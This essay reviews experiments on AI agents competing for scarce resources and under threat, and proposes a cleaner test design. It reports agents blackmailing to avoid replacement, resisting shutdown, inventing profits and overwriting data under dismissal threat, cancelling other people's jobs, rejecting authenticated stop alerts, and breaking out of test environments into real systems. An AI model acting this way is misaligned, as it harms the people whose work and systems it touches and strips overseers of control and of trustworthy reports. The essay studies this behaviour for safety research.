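Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, found that agents attacked most when they needed the least food. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared a grid with a fixed supply of food, and Pasichnyk varied how much each had to eat per turn. The agents made 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another when each needed 2 units, but only 19 when each needed 7.

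But the hungrier agents had less time to fight, because all but one died within 20 turns, while the runs at 2 units lasted 60. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 percent to 9 percent. Pasichnyk ran most levels just once, so the difference could be luck. Even so, attack counts can mislead if they don't account for how long the attackers live.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small open models earned energy by answering exam questions and used it up by generating text, including their private reasoning. An agent that ran out became inactive unless another agent donated some energy. In the standard version, agents told to maximize the group's total energy often revived each other. Donations made up 29 percent of one agent's actions, and some agents gave away so much that they ran out themselves.

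Hansen and colleagues then cut the energy needed for thinking by half to two-thirds, depending on the model. No agent ran out of energy, and donations stopped completely. Agents also chose the same question more often and had to split the reward, partly because more of them were still active. Agents stopped helping once no one needed help, which is a small-scale version of Hume's point that people would stop upholding the rules of property if everyone had plenty.

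In a separate test, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. One of the five models did this four times, only when told to maximize its own energy. Hansen and colleagues did not test sabotage in the version where thinking used little energy or the one with half as many questions, so they could not tell whether scarcity made sabotage more likely.

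### Newer models sharing a budget

Agents increasingly share real resources on behalf of different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a night on which 4 to 16 researchers each leave an agent to run a list of jobs. The agents share one AI usage budget, which is too small for everyone's jobs. They can message each other, start their own jobs and cancel anyone's.

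Some models often canceled or scaled down other people's jobs without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total, so a developer who measured only the group's output might reward the interference.

The groups did badly mainly for reasons other than greed. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Most agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent whose only task was to direct the others, the Claude teams did better at every size, with no increase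 in the budget.

The budget was always too small, so nobody knows whether a larger one would have stopped the GPT and Qwen agents from canceling other people's work. But all the models faced the same kind of shortage, and Opus 5 never took from others. A shortage gives agents an incentive to interfere, and how they respond depends heavily on their training.

### Threats that have nothing to do with scarcity

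A plan to replace an AI can also put it under pressure. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to the email of fictional companies. In some versions, a model learned that it would soon be replaced and found a secret it could use against the person responsible. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed that person. Free electricity would not have removed the threat of replacement, so the blackmail is closer to the security motive than to competition for resources.

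How often models behave this way depends greatly on the scenario. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 situations and found blackmail rates of about 1 percent for GPT-5 and 0.35 percent for Claude 4.5. The older GPT-4.1 also scored 0.35 percent, so the low rates don't show that newer models have improved. Resistance to shutdown was more common, at 18 percent for GPT-5 and 13 percent for Claude 4.5. In about 41 percent of the situations, no model behaved in a risky way.

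Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, put four models in charge of a company's accounts and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. Each model worked through the same five years of figures in five separate runs. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. In the third losing year, three of the models each invented a profit in four of their five runs, and the fourth did so in two. They often overwrote the original data as well. The profitable years don't isolate the effect of the threat, because the models had no losses to hide. Isolating it would require a comparison with equally bad years in which the models faced no threat of dismissal.

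*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) compared how AI models did the same work with and without a threat. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, carried out 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux computer. In half the runs, the models were told they would be terminated if fewer than 70 percent of their tests passed. Another AI model checked whether they had gathered resources, gained access or resisted control beyond what a task required.

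The checking model flagged 14 of 700 tasks (2 percent) in the basic version and 7 of 700 (1 percent) when Azarm and colleagues added only the threat, a difference that could easily be chance. After correction for the checking model's mistakes, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate because it often started tasks that nobody had assigned to it, apparently out of confusion.

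Each task lasted at most 25 turns, so extra power had little time to become useful. Low rates on such short tasks are weak evidence about an AI that plans years ahead, as Carlsmith's framework implies.

The same models were much less willing to stop work when told to. Azarm and colleagues sent them a security alert containing a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the alert in 60 to 70 percent of cases because it thought the message was a trick, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs, often asking for better proof. Humans can therefore lose control of an AI that doesn't want power but doubts who is giving the order.

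*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies conflict in a game without resources. Each turn, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 with each of four models.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
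|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of turns | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten turns | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

Nearly all the attacks in the basic version came on the first turn. Some agents explained that they wanted to strike before the other did, but fear may not have been their only motive, because under the rules agents also gain by attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. Messages reduced attacks by about a third, even though the messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs.

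### Break-ins during real tests

In July 2026, AI companies reported that their models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

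Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

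Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. This time Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions.

In the four cases that Anthropic assessed, the models were trying to finish an exercise and involved other people's systems in it. Cheaper energy would not have changed that. Nor would it make access to a particular computer plentiful, even if a defender of the abundance argument counted that access as a scarce resource. On that definition, scarce resources would include anything that an AI needs for its task and somebody else controls, including permission, and producing more energy cannot make all of those things plentiful. The incidents were far too small to disempower anyone, and the models were doing a version of what their testers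 had asked, so the incidents are evidence of carelessness about other people's property rather than of a plan to seize power.

### What a clean test would vary and measure

A test of whether abundance removes an AI agent's incentive to disempower humans would have to vary the agent's resources and the threat to it separately. Energy would be scarce in some runs and plentiful in others, and humans would be able to switch the agent off in half of each. The table shows what a capable agent that cared nothing for humans would do if it could act without risk to itself.

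| Situation | If scarcity is its only motive | If it also wants security |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce energy, no off-switch | Takes energy from humans | Takes energy from humans |
| Scarce energy, humans hold an off-switch | Takes energy from humans | Takes energy and disables the switch |
| Plentiful energy, no off-switch | Leaves humans alone | Leaves humans alone |
| Plentiful energy, humans hold an off-switch | Leaves humans alone | Disables the switch |

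The last row matters most because it separates having enough resources from facing no threat. None of these experiments varied the agent's supplies while also exposing it to a threat from humans that it could remove.

The experimenter would also need to vary the agent's goal, for example between answering 100 questions and answering as many as possible. They should vary the price and quantity of resources separately, since cheap energy may still run short. Some agents should expect abundance to last and others a later shortage. Every version should let the agent attack, trade or do nothing, and these options should have neutral names, because a model can infer from a label such as "forbidden" which answer its developers would like.

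A test of whether abundance removes the incentive to disempower humans should record both attacks and whether humans can still overrule the agent at the end. The second measure matters even if the agent treated them well, because disempowerment is lasting. The test should also measure how strong the incentive is, for example by raising the chance that a takeover succeeds until the agent attempts one. It could include an action that harms humans and gains the agent nothing. If agents choose that action as often as a profitable theft, they are probably confused or careless, and their behavior reveals little about incentives.

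Six or ten runs per version would rarely be enough to draw a conclusion. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 50 to 25 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance, an experimenter needs about 58 independent runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent takes about 2,300 runs of each. The experimenter would also have to find out whether the models believed the situation was real, because one sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behavior.

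Paliskara and colleagues could start by setting the shared budget in *Worse Together* at half of what the jobs require, exactly enough, and ten times as much, and letting the researchers shut down agents in only some runs. If agents with ten times the budget they needed still canceled other people's jobs or locked the researchers out of the controls, a shortage of computing power could not be the reason.
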